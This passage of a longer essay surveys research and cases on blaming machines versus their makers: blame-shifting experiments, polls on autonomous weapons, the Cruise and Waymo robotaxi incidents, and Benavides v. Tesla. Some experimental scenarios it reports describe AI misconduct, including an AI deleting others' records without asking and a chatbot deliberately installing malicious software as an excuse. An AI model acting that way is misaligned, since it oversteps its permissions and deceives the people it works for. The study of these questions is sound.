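The reply works best when somebody knowingly took a risk, but it blames them for a different wrong. Sending out an unpredictable aircraft is reckless, which is not the same as ordering the murder of prisoners. The reply also doesn't cover cases in which everyone took all reasonable precautions. Breakdowns can happen despite such precautions too, since perhaps no inspection would have revealed the flaw in the brake hose. Matthias accepts that when a remotely controlled vehicle disappears into a hole during a Martian sandstorm, nobody is to blame and society bears the loss.

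The gap is also narrower for a van that stops learning before it leaves the factory. The Mars vehicle kept learning after its makers could no longer test it. A company that freezes its software before release can test the same version that later encounters the cyclist, though not on every street.

Machine decisions may differ from malfunctions in how strongly people want a culprit. The philosopher John Danaher predicts a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish somebody for a harm although nobody deserves it. Kneer and Christen tested this by giving Sparrow's story to 307 people from the US, Japan and Germany. Some read that a human pilot had bombed the surrendering soldiers, and others that an AI had. The study compares a machine with a human making the same decision and does not involve a malfunction.

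Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, but on average still rated its responsibility above the midpoint of the seven-point scale. They held the general more responsible for sending an AI than for sending a human. Kneer and Christen report that the average for the pilot (human or AI) and general together did not differ significantly between the versions, so participants seem to have shifted to the general much of the responsibility they did not assign to the AI. This shift matches Nyholm's view only partly, because participants held the general who sent an AI less responsible than a human pilot who dropped the bomb himself.

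### When the machine cannot be at fault

A court cannot leave fault with a machine, because a machine is not a legal person. Nguyen and colleagues studied what people do with the blame when they learn this. They asked 199 US adults to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI and a loss of $100,000. Each participant judged two of four cases:

- **Fake kidnapping:** A fan cloned an influencer's voice and shared the recordings, and a scammer used one to get a ransom from her husband.
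- **Weight-loss plan:** A man with a kidney condition ignored an AI's advice to see a doctor, followed its diet, fasted on a friend's suggestion and ended up in hospital.
- **Leaked manuscript:** An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which learned parts of it and reproduced them for strangers.
- **Data loss:** A restaurant owner asked an AI to fix a slow website, and it deleted a neighbour's business records from the server they shared.

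Participants first divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. The researchers then told participants that the AI could not bear fault and had them divide the fault again among the other three. The experiment did not compare decisions with malfunctions or machines with humans.

Among the 190 participants who passed the reading checks on both cases, 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one. The 190 participants did so in about 40% of answers about the manuscript and 37% about the lost data, but only 16% about the kidnapping and 10% about the diet. In the kidnapping scenario, there was no evidence that the scammer had played the AI's recording, and in the diet scenario, the diet itself was safe.

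The data loss case comes closest to a machine decision. The AI found the server full, assumed that old records were irrelevant and deleted them without asking. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for not checking with anyone first. Another gave it 35%, reasoning that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to.

If the agency view is correct, people who see more agency in AI should blame it more. The correlation between perceived agency and blame was only 0.12, and the margin of error included zero. However, the researchers asked about agency in the AI systems that participants used in daily life, and people may see the AI in the story differently.

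When participants could no longer blame the AI, they often gave part of its share to the victim or the user. Three participants had first divided the fault for the leaked manuscript identically, giving 10% to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI, but they reassigned the AI's 15% differently. The table shows what the author would recover if the law reduced his compensation by his own share of the fault and made each defendant pay only for theirs.

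| What the participant did | Author's fault | Company's fault | Editor's fault | Author recovers | If the editor has no money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it all to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Raised every share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Moved fault to the author and editor | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

The author loses $15,000 if the jury follows the last participant instead of the one who gave the AI's share to the company. He loses $25,000 if the editor cannot pay. Where the law bars recovery by any victim who is even slightly at fault, he would get nothing from any of the three.

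How often such shifts happen depends on what counts as one. If the company should absorb all of the AI's fault, as an employer does for an employee, blame shifted to the victim or user in 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI. But removing the AI's 15% and keeping the other shares in proportion also raises the author's share, from 10% to about 11.8%. If only increases larger than the proportional one count, blame shifted in 27% of answers. The 27% figure is better evidence that people redirect blame, while the 73% figure is closer to what victims and users would lose. Some people may also have changed their minds between answers, which the study could have checked by having a group divide the fault again with the AI still on the list.

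Nguyen and colleagues propose letting victims collect everything they are owed from any careless company or user, whatever that party's share of fault. The author in the last row could then recover the full $75,000 from the company if the editor had no money, but he would still lose the $15,000 that moved with his own share of fault. Such rules might lead jurors to invent fault in a rich company to help a victim. But when the researchers explained rules that depended on a threshold of fault, participants moved a share across the threshold in only 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had not heard the rules.

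### Blaming the AI, its developer and its user

The percentages in that experiment had to add up to 100, so anyone who blamed the AI more had to blame others less. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, avoided this by asking about the AI, its developer and its user on separate scales from 0 to 6. Across three studies, 1,153 people read about an AI that turned down a job applicant or classified an emergency patient as non-critical. The AI gave no reason, an ordinary reason such as lack of experience, or a discriminatory one, such as that the applicant was a woman. The studies compared these versions of the AI's decision with one another, not with a malfunction or a human making the same decision.

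A discriminatory reason increased blame for the developer and, to a lesser extent, the user, but had almost no effect on blame for the AI. This fits poorly with the agency view, because under the Path Model a bad reason should make a choice more blameworthy. Participants seem instead to have treated the AI's reason as evidence about the people behind it. The patient's death increased blame for all three, most of all for the hospital that used the AI.

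Blame for the AI depended mainly on whether people thought it made sense to blame a machine. Lima and colleagues sorted participants' written explanations and compared them with the blame ratings. People who described the machine as a culprit blamed it about 1.8 points more than others did, after adjusting for their other comments. They also blamed the developer about 0.3 points more, and the user about the same, so blaming the AI did not seem to reduce blame for its developer.

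People who stressed that humans had programmed the AI blamed it about one point less and the developer half a point more. Participants were not assigned these opinions, so the ratings cannot show whether blaming one party made them blame another more or less.

### One driver or two

Two sets of experiments on cars seem to conflict. Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, found that people blamed the human more. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed the machine more. Neither set compares blame for a machine's decision with blame for its malfunction.

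Awad and colleagues described cars with two drivers, one driving and the other monitoring and able to take over. In the main stories, the first driver stayed on course towards a pedestrian instead of swerving, the second failed to intervene, and the pedestrian died. Participants rated both drivers from 0 to 100 for blame and for causing the death. When one driver was a human and the other a machine, the human scored about 17 points higher. When only one driver made a mistake, by wrongly taking over, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine.

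The 17-point gap appeared because people judged the machine less harshly when it shared the car with a human. In a study of 382 people, ratings of the car and its company averaged about 76 when a machine drove alone, 60 when a human monitored it, and 49 when it monitored a human. The monitoring role cannot fully explain the gap, because the human scored higher than the machine in either role. The title of *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* suggests that drivers may even be blamed for crashes they could not reasonably avoid, which would make them a moral crumple zone.

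In two studies with 198 and 317 people, Franklin and colleagues gave each story only one driver, which was human for some participants and a machine for others. Participants blamed the machines more for the same mistakes, but the difference was only a few points out of 100, and in the second study it was inconclusive for simple driving situations.

The results are compatible because the studies measured blame in different situations. Participants in the study by Awad and colleagues compared a human and a machine that shared control of a car, while those in the study by Franklin and colleagues had no second driver to compare. The same person might give 76 points of blame to a machine driving alone and 70 to a human driving alone, but when the two share a car and both fail, still give the human 70 and give the machine only 60.

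The gap shrank to less than four points when Awad and colleagues had the drivers choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. This version is the closest to the van's swerve. People may therefore be more willing to excuse a machine that drives alongside a human when it misses a danger than when it chooses whom to hit, though ratings were also lower overall in this version.

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, studied cases in which a human and a machine acted independently of each other. Their 628 participants read about driving, medicine and military decisions. They blamed whichever party had broken a norm, and blamed humans and machines about equally for doing so. In the last of the three studies, the more they blamed one party, the less they blamed the other. These studies also compare a machine with a human.

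### Whether blame for the machine adds to the total

Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, asked 2,647 people about a collision apparently caused by either a taxi driver or a self-driving car. Participants at first blamed the car slightly more than the driver, but the difference disappeared once they had learned more about the crash. They still blamed the taxi company much more when the car drove itself, giving it 68 points out of 100, compared with 35 when a person drove. The injured driver of the other vehicle also received slightly more blame when the car drove itself, at 26 points compared with 21.

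The same experiment also compared versions of the machine's behaviour, none of which described a breakdown. Learning that the crash was intentional raised final blame by about 12 points for the human driver and 6 for the car, close to the two-to-one ratio in Hidalgo and colleagues' model.

The findings can be reconciled if people treat the machine's makers differently from someone who acts alongside it. A second driver is another possible explanation for a crash, so blame for one can reduce blame for the other, as Meier and colleagues found. A developer is not a competing explanation, because the developer built the machine, and if the van did something terrible, that may count as evidence against whoever designed it. The general who sent an AI pilot also received more blame than the one who sent a human.

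Blaming the machine probably increases the total blame when people can blame as many parties as they like, but it takes blame from people when a jury has to divide a fixed amount or when another driver is the obvious alternative. This conclusion is tentative because much of the evidence for an increase comes from comparing a self-driving car with a human driver, which changes the company's role as well as the driver's. The company that runs a driverless taxi may simply seem to have done more.

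A better test would keep the van and its company the same and vary only whether participants can blame the van. Some would read about the swerve and others about the burst brake line. For each accident, half the participants would rate the van and the company on separate scales, and the other half would rate only the company. If the company's rating were lower when participants also rated the van, blaming the machine would be reducing the blame on people. With about 400 people in each of the four groups, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 0.2 standard deviations for either accident. Participants should also set a fine for the company, because they might give it the same blame rating but a smaller fine.

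The company's rating should change little after the burst line, since few people would seriously consider blaming the van. If it fell after the swerve, companies would have a reason to describe accidents as choices made by their software. Danaher warns that manufacturers could exploit people's willingness to blame robots.

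## What opinion surveys and public reactions show

People may object to autonomous machines because they dislike the idea of a machine choosing whom to hurt, or because they expect machines to fail. Whether companies would gain from describing accidents as their software's choices depends on which objection people hold, but pollsters rarely separate the two. Someone asked about an "autonomous" car or weapon has to guess how often it goes wrong, so the answer may reflect either objection or both.

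### Polls about machines that kill

Polls about weapons come closest to asking about a machine's choice, because some questions state that no human will approve the killing. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, conducted in January 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

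That system was the least popular use in every country. Removing human oversight also reduced support more for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones. Even so, the system's average rating fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the UK, where it was 3.89.

Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether people objected on principle, for example whether they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Those who objected rated the autonomous system lower, but people's general view of AI's benefits predicted their rating about four times as strongly. The objection was almost unrelated to support for the six uses taken together, so people who object to machines deciding to kill don't seem to extend that objection to military AI in general.

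The question about the autonomous system gave no error rate, so the ratings can't show how much of the resistance came from fear of mistakes. It also described a defensive weapon, which may have made the idea more acceptable. In an older poll, *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Ipsos asked about weapons that would select and attack targets independently in war. The two polls differ too much in wording and countries to show whether opinion has softened.

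Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, cite polling in which 66% of opponents of autonomous weapons said that letting machines decide to kill would "cross a moral line", while 42% worried about technical malfunctions. The poll doesn't cleanly separate the two concerns, because people could give several reasons, and someone who worried about malfunctions may have been imagining a weapon that works properly but mistakes a farmer for a soldier.

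### Holding the error rate constant

Rosendorf and colleagues ran an experiment to test how far fear of error explains opposition to autonomous weapons. They asked 999 Americans to imagine a military operation against insurgents and say which of two drones they would prefer the commander to use. A human pilot would choose the target for one drone, and a computer program would for the other. The researchers varied the information participants received about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

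| Risk of misidentifying civilians | Preferred the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | About 13% |
| Slightly higher for the human-piloted drone | About 61% |
| Much higher for the human-piloted drone | About 66% |

The last three percentages are estimates based on the odds ratios that Rosendorf and colleagues report. For example, a preference of 7% corresponds to odds of about 0.075. Stating that the risks were equal doubled the odds to about 0.15, which is a preference of 13%. The difference between the last two rows is not statistically significant.

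Nearly nine in ten participants wanted the human pilot even when told the risks were equal, so fear of error does not seem to be their only objection to the autonomous drone. Some may not have believed the figures. In a separate survey, 300 people estimated the risk of misidentification at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the human-piloted one. But even those who thought the risks were roughly equal tended to prefer the human pilot.

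The objection seems widespread but weak for most people. Participants had to choose one of two drones, so even a slight dislike of letting a program pick the target could decide their choice when the drones were otherwise equal. About half of all participants then switched when the program's drone posed a modestly lower risk to civilians. About a third wanted the human pilot even at a much higher risk. They may have objected more strongly to a machine choosing the target, or they may have distrusted the statistics.

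Worry about a responsibility gap doesn't explain the preference well. In another survey of 1,037 people, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilians killed by an autonomous drone. But in the main experiment, telling participants that military officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths did not significantly increase support for the autonomous drone.

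The reaction to error rates does not seem unique to Americans. *Mind over Metal*, a later experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, covered the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about targeting risks, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* The preference for human control may be less universal. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2024 Japanese study whose participants showed no significant preference for remote-controlled weapons over fully autonomous ones.

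Rosendorf and colleagues' experiment compares a machine's choice of target with a human's. The error it describes is a performance shortfall, since a drone can mistake a civilian for an insurgent even when nothing in it is broken. To test attitudes to malfunctions, the experiment would need another version in which a broken fin sends the missile into a house. If people accepted that risk more readily than an equal risk of the program choosing the wrong house, they would be objecting specifically to the program making the choice.

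### How safe a self-driving car must be

People also demand a lot from self-driving cars. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked a nationally representative sample of Americans how much safer than the average human driver a ride-sharing company's car or driver would have to be before they would ride with it. About half of the 1,745 people in the analysis answered about a self-driving car, and the rest about a human driver. Answers could range from 0% (the average accident rate) to 100% (no accidents).

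Only 11% of respondents were willing to ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. But Shariff and colleagues cite a report by the research organisation RAND, which estimated that allowing self-driving cars onto the road at that level of safety, instead of waiting until they were nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

People set this high standard partly because they think they drive very well themselves. The median participant believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Someone who believes this would expect to be less safe in a car that avoids only 10% of accidents. People who rated their own driving more highly also demanded more safety. Some of this confidence may be justified if a few bad drivers cause many of the crashes, but Shariff and colleagues consider it greatly inflated.

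Another reason is that people dislike relying on algorithms, though this dislike appeared only at high levels of safety. When the car or driver would avoid 10% of accidents, people were not significantly more willing to ride with a human than in the car. The difference was clear at 75% and larger at 90%. Among people who did not think they were safe enough to avoid 90% of accidents themselves, the odds of accepting a human driver that safe were about twice the odds of accepting an equally safe car.

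Much of the demand for safety is not specific to machines, because people set a high standard for human drivers too. The rest might come from an objection to cars making choices, but Shariff and colleagues compared a machine with a human without telling participants what caused the accidents. The participants' answers therefore don't separate objections to a computer freezing from objections to a car choosing to swerve into a cyclist.

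People's expectations of a machine's abilities may also affect how much they blame it. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, participants blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers in five of six accidents that were identical except for the driver. They blamed the human more in the sixth, which a human could have foreseen more easily. This result also comes from comparing machines with humans, but it suggests that people judge cars partly by whether they performed as expected. People might therefore put considerable blame on the van that mistakes a cyclist for a shadow, even though it did not trade off anyone's safety.

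### A dragged pedestrian and a flooded road

Real accidents show how officials and companies respond to harm. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over, dragging her roughly 20 feet.

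*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from investigators' reports. The software had misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact, so it started a pullover instead of making an emergency stop. An error in its map contributed, because the car was already in the outermost lane. A side camera showed the woman's legs, which the software briefly detected but did not classify. After almost six seconds, it detected that its wheels were slipping and began to stop, but it did not detect that someone was trapped. The investigators identified no hardware or software failure.

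The car was designed to pull over, but the pullover resembles the van's mistake about the shadow more than the van's swerve. The software chose a harmful course without recognising that a person was under the car, and it did not rank her safety below anyone else's. The first impact was also partly a performance shortfall. The car would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the collision, but it sped up slightly and sent no braking command for another half-second.

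California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash. The company halted its driverless cars nationwide, its chief executive left, and it later cut 24% of its workforce.

The reaction was much milder when an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a stretch of road too flooded to cross on 20 April 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Vehicle Drove on a Flooded Road* (2026), the company recalled 3,791 vehicles to fix "a software issue" and restricted how they operated while it worked on a permanent remedy.

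NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo robotaxis that "may slow but not stop" after detecting a lane that might be too flooded to cross. On that description, the software continued despite detecting the hazard. This is closer to a machine decision than the Cruise pullover was, since the Cruise car never recognised the person it was dragging. Fox 32 Chicago's headline, *Waymo recalls nearly 3,800 robotaxis for glitch*, nevertheless makes the problem sound like a coding error.

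WTVD's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) described another Waymo recall in similar terms. The recalled cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons, which could combine. The car might fail to recognise the zone, or it might be "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other hazards. The second reason concerns how the software ranked risks, but a reader who saw only the headline would probably imagine a bug.

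The two cases differ in ways that could explain the regulators' responses, so they can't support the conclusion that regulators punish a robotaxi's programmed choices and forgive its software faults. One woman suffered serious injuries in San Francisco, while nobody was inside the car on the flooded road. Cruise also treated its crash partly as a software problem, updating the software and issuing a recall in November 2023.

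Cruise was also less open about the crash. Fortune (2024) reported that the company initially told some regulators that the car stopped after hitting the woman, without mentioning the dragging. According to Cruise's summary of a law firm's investigation, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before meetings with officials the next day. Staff planned to let a video "speak for itself", but poor internet connections probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing it properly. The law firm found no proof that anyone meant to mislead the regulators, but it called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". California gave the failure to disclose the dragging as one of its reasons for the suspension.

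Describing a problem as a software fault has not spared Waymo from scrutiny either. In December 2025 it agreed to a recall because its cars sometimes slowed or stopped for a school bus and then kept going. It had already updated the software, but *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reported that a Texas school district had counted five more incidents after the update. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reported that in November 2026 NHTSA was investigating continuing violations.

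That month, California also barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. Days later, the company issued two more recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, which could enter closed freeway lanes or fail to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

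Regulators may have cared more about whether people were injured, how candid the companies were and whether the problem recurred than about whether the harm came from a decision by the software or a malfunction. Officials and companies have legal duties and business interests, so their reactions are only indirect evidence of what the public thinks.

### Blaming other AIs for the actions of one

Koopman expected the Cruise crash to have lasting effects across the industry, which would mean that one company's accident harmed others. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) tested whether one AI's bad behaviour lowers people's opinion of other AIs. In their first experiment, 720 Americans read about either a chatbot or a human assistant at work. In the immoral version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and this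 disrupted everyone else's work. In the neutral version, the assistant installed ordinary, necessary software.

Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to act immorally. In a second experiment, 684 people read the same story about an assistant called Ezal, who was either an AI or a human, and rated AIs and humans in general.

| Group that participants rated | After a neutral act | After an immoral act |
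|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In Manoli and colleagues' first experiment, a chatbot assistant's misconduct made people think worse of chatbot assistants, and a human assistant's misconduct made them think worse of human assistants. The two effects did not differ significantly. In the second experiment, one AI's misconduct made people think worse of AIs in general, but one human's misconduct did not make them think worse of humans in general. The researchers suggest that people see AIs as much alike but know how varied humans are.

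The "double standard" refers to how much one act changed people's opinion. Even after reading about the immoral AI, participants still thought AIs in general were less likely than humans to behave immorally. They also judged Ezal slightly less harshly when Ezal was an AI than when Ezal was a human.

These experiments compare a machine's deliberate wrongdoing with its ordinary behaviour, and a machine with a human. Neither includes a malfunction, so they can't show whether a choice damages the reputation of other AIs more than a breakdown does. Earlier research that Manoli and colleagues cite suggests that an AI can damage the reputation of other AIs without deliberate wrongdoing. In experiments with more than 3,000 participants, Longoni and colleagues found that people generalised more from one AI's wrong decision about welfare benefits to other AIs than from one human's mistake to other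 humans.

Generalising from one car to another is sensible when they share software, because they also share its weaknesses. But a Cruise car dragging a pedestrian is only weak evidence about Waymo's cars, because a different company designed and tested them. People who think of AIs as one group may overlook that difference, and a careful company could then lose customers because of a competitor's accident, whether the competitor's car made a bad decision or malfunctioned.

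## How product liability law treats faults and design choices

A cyclist who sues the maker of the delivery van has to prove that the van was defective, which is easier under American law for some causes of the accident than for others. Judges often consult the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and academics. The Restatement isn't binding, and states differ in how much of it they follow.

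### Ways to prove a defect

Under the Restatement, a maker is strictly liable for a manufacturing defect, even if it took all possible care. The cyclist has to show that the van differed from its specification and that the difference caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless.

To prove a design defect, the cyclist must usually show that the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk with a reasonable alternative design, and that the van was not reasonably safe without it. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, explain that states gradually added this reasonableness requirement out of concern that pure strict liability was too harsh on defendants.

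Section 3 of the Restatement helps victims who cannot identify the defect. Under this rule, often called the malfunction doctrine, a jury may infer a defect from the accident itself if defects ordinarily cause that kind of accident and this one was not due solely to other causes. Suppose the van's brakes failed on its first day and a fire then destroyed the hose. The cyclist could win without showing what was wrong with the hose, and the jury would not have to decide whether the flaw was in manufacture or design.

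Some states still apply an older consumer-expectations test, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under this test, the cyclist doesn't have to propose a safer design for the van. But courts have found the test unsuitable for technology that ordinary consumers don't understand, which may include a van's planning software.

A maker can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger. But a warning in the owner's manual gives the maker little protection against a claim by the cyclist, who never saw it.

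### The four vans in court

The burst brake line is a manufacturing defect if the hose was weaker than its specification when the maker sold the van. Proving that no inspection could have revealed the flaw would not help the maker, although under the Path Model that would be a reason to blame nobody. The claim fails if the hose was sound when sold but neglected later. It becomes a design claim if the hose met a specification that was too weak, as might happen when a company deliberately buys cheaper hoses.

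A court would probably treat the coding error as a design defect because it is in every van, even though it too seems like a breakdown. Floridi and colleagues would classify it the same way. If only one van had received a corrupted copy of the software, that would be a manufacturing defect. The cyclist loses little by having to bring a design claim, because the alternative design is the same program without the mistake, and the maker could hardly argue that this is unreasonable.

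A cyclist hit because the vehicle mistook them for a shadow would need more evidence. The cyclist would have to show that better training data or another sensor would have let the vehicle detect them at a reasonable cost. Marchant and Bazzi nevertheless expect makers to lose most such cases. They would presume that an automated vehicle is defective if it breaks a traffic rule and causes a crash, and they expect plaintiffs to rely on section 3.

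Marchant and Bazzi give the example of a car that runs a red light after mistaking a green balloon for a green light. The maker might truthfully say that it never foresaw the balloon, but they think a jury would still make it pay, because it released a car that it knew might behave dangerously in situations nobody had anticipated.

The maker also could not easily defend itself by showing that its vans were safer overall. General Motors argued that its pickup trucks with side-mounted fuel tanks were safer than rival trucks across all collisions, even if they did slightly worse when hit from the side. Juries looked only at the side collisions. Marchant and Bazzi expect courts to compare automated vehicles mainly with one another rather than with human drivers, so Woods's argument about alternatives may matter little at this stage of a trial.

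The swerve is probably the hardest case for the cyclist to win. The obvious alternative is to brake in a straight line, but the Restatement's commentary rules out alternatives that introduce equal or greater dangers. If braking would hit both pedestrians more than half the time, it would injure more people on average than the swerve, and the cyclist would have no safer design to propose.

A jury might still infer a defect if the swerve broke a traffic rule. Marchant and Bazzi suggest that the maker could then plead "excuse" because the van deliberately hit one person to avoid a worse crash. The plaintiff's lawyers would attack the maker's programmed priorities. Jurors who ignored GM's overall figures might also ignore two pedestrians who were never hurt. If the van had swerved only to avoid scratching a parked car, the excuse would fail and the better design would be obvious.

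The burst line can therefore be the easiest claim to win, even though people would probably blame the van least for it. Strict liability for manufacturing defects makes the company pay for the occasional bad hose regardless of blame, and the company can spread the cost over the price of every van. A design claim is more disruptive because it implies that every van of that model is defective, so courts generally want to see a better design before they hold the company liable.

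### When juries punish

The cyclist's advantage reverses for punitive damages, which require much worse conduct than selling a defective product. A company that took every precaution and still sold one faulty hose has done nothing that deserves punishment, while a jury might call a company reckless if it knowingly gave cyclists' safety the lowest priority.

Marchant and Bazzi review research on jurors and predict that makers of automated vehicles will face larger and more frequent punitive awards than carmakers have in the past. The research mostly compares one company or technology with another, and none of it compares a machine's decision with its malfunction. Some of the tendencies they describe would apply to both decisions and malfunctions. After a crash, for example, a plaintiff's expert can usually find a few lines of code that would have prevented it at almost no cost, whether the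 original code contained a mistake or an unpopular priority.

Juries also react to what the company did. Viscusi found that a careful risk analysis doesn't protect a company, and Marchant and Bazzi note that a jury shown GM's fuel-tank memo awarded $4.9 billion in 1999. They also expect safety claims to backfire, because makers need to tell the public that their vehicles are safer than human drivers, and a jury may then see a crash as a betrayal.

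Jurors can also be poor at judging rates. In one experiment that Marchant and Bazzi cite, people compared two chemical companies that had each had two accidents, one in 10,000 trips and the other in 50,000. They judged the companies equally reckless, although the first had five times the accident rate. This could help a maker if updates keep its total number of accidents small.

According to an analysis that Marchant and Bazzi cite, companies most often incur punitive damages by failing to gather enough safety information, failing to fix a danger they know about, or misleading the public. People at the company do all of these things, and they can do them with a bad batch of hoses as well as with bad software. Punitive damages therefore fit the view that blames makers for their own choices much better than the view that blames the machine.

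### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a crash involving Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steered the car and controlled its speed while the driver was supposed to watch the road. On 25 April 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, the driver, George McGee, pressed the accelerator to override the system's 45 mph limit for that road, then dropped his phone and reached down for it. His Model S went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck a couple standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

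According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian but gave no audible warning and never applied its emergency brakes. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family made four claims, and Judge Beth Bloom let two go to trial.

| Claim | Judge's ruling | Main reason |
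|---|---|---|
| Design defect | Allowed | Experts gave evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent and that Tesla let them use it on unsuitable roads |
| Failure to warn | Allowed | The on-screen messages did not mention the risk of injury or death, and the electronic manual may have been hard to access |
| Manufacturing defect | Dismissed | Nothing suggested that McGee's car differed from its intended design |
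| Negligent misrepresentation | Dismissed | The victims themselves had not relied on anything Tesla said |

The plaintiffs tried to save the manufacturing claim by arguing that experts had not yet worked out how to classify mistakes in AI software. Bloom called the argument specious. Even with new technology, the plaintiffs needed evidence that something had gone wrong when this particular car was produced. Her ruling supports treating the van's coding error as a design defect.

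The design claim concerned how Autopilot interacted with its driver. In three months McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, and he had often restored Autopilot by pulling over, parking and setting off again. The plaintiffs' experts gave the jury an alternative design, saying that Tesla could have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for, as Cadillac already did with its own system.

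Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash, and it had refused a $60 million settlement offer, Fortune (2025) reported. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

Florida allows punitive damages against a carmaker only if it showed a disregard for life equivalent to manslaughter. In February 2025, a state appeals court refused them in another Autopilot case, finding that the system was state of the art. Judge Bloom ruled that her case was different because the plaintiffs had evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have reduced it. Federal investigators had recommended restricting such systems to suitable roads, and Tesla had not done so.

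Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. In July, Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The states asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, which would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million.

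The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) has also filed a brief objecting to any duty to install safety features that are not standard in the industry. The Chamber lists the appeal as pending.

Lawyers describe the basis of the verdict differently. The law firm Clyde & Co's *Latest Verdict Against Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturer Will Embolden Plaintiffs with Similar Claims* (2025) emphasises the argument that Tesla oversold Autopilot. Marquette University Law School's blog post *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* emphasises the design theories about unsuitable roads and inattentive drivers. Bloom had dismissed the claim based directly on Tesla's statements, so the case was legally about design and warnings, but the marketing still served as evidence. One commercial said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Such statements helped persuade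 Bloom that the danger of relying on Autopilot might not be obvious to drivers, and that a jury could consider punitive damages.

Nobody established before the trial why the car didn't brake. McGee thought it had malfunctioned. One of the plaintiffs' experts agreed, but could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking had failed independently. Tesla said nothing had failed, because it had designed the braking to respond to vehicles ahead in the same lane, not to the side of a parked one. The jury could find the design defective without resolving this dispute, since the theories about roads and driver attention did not depend on it.

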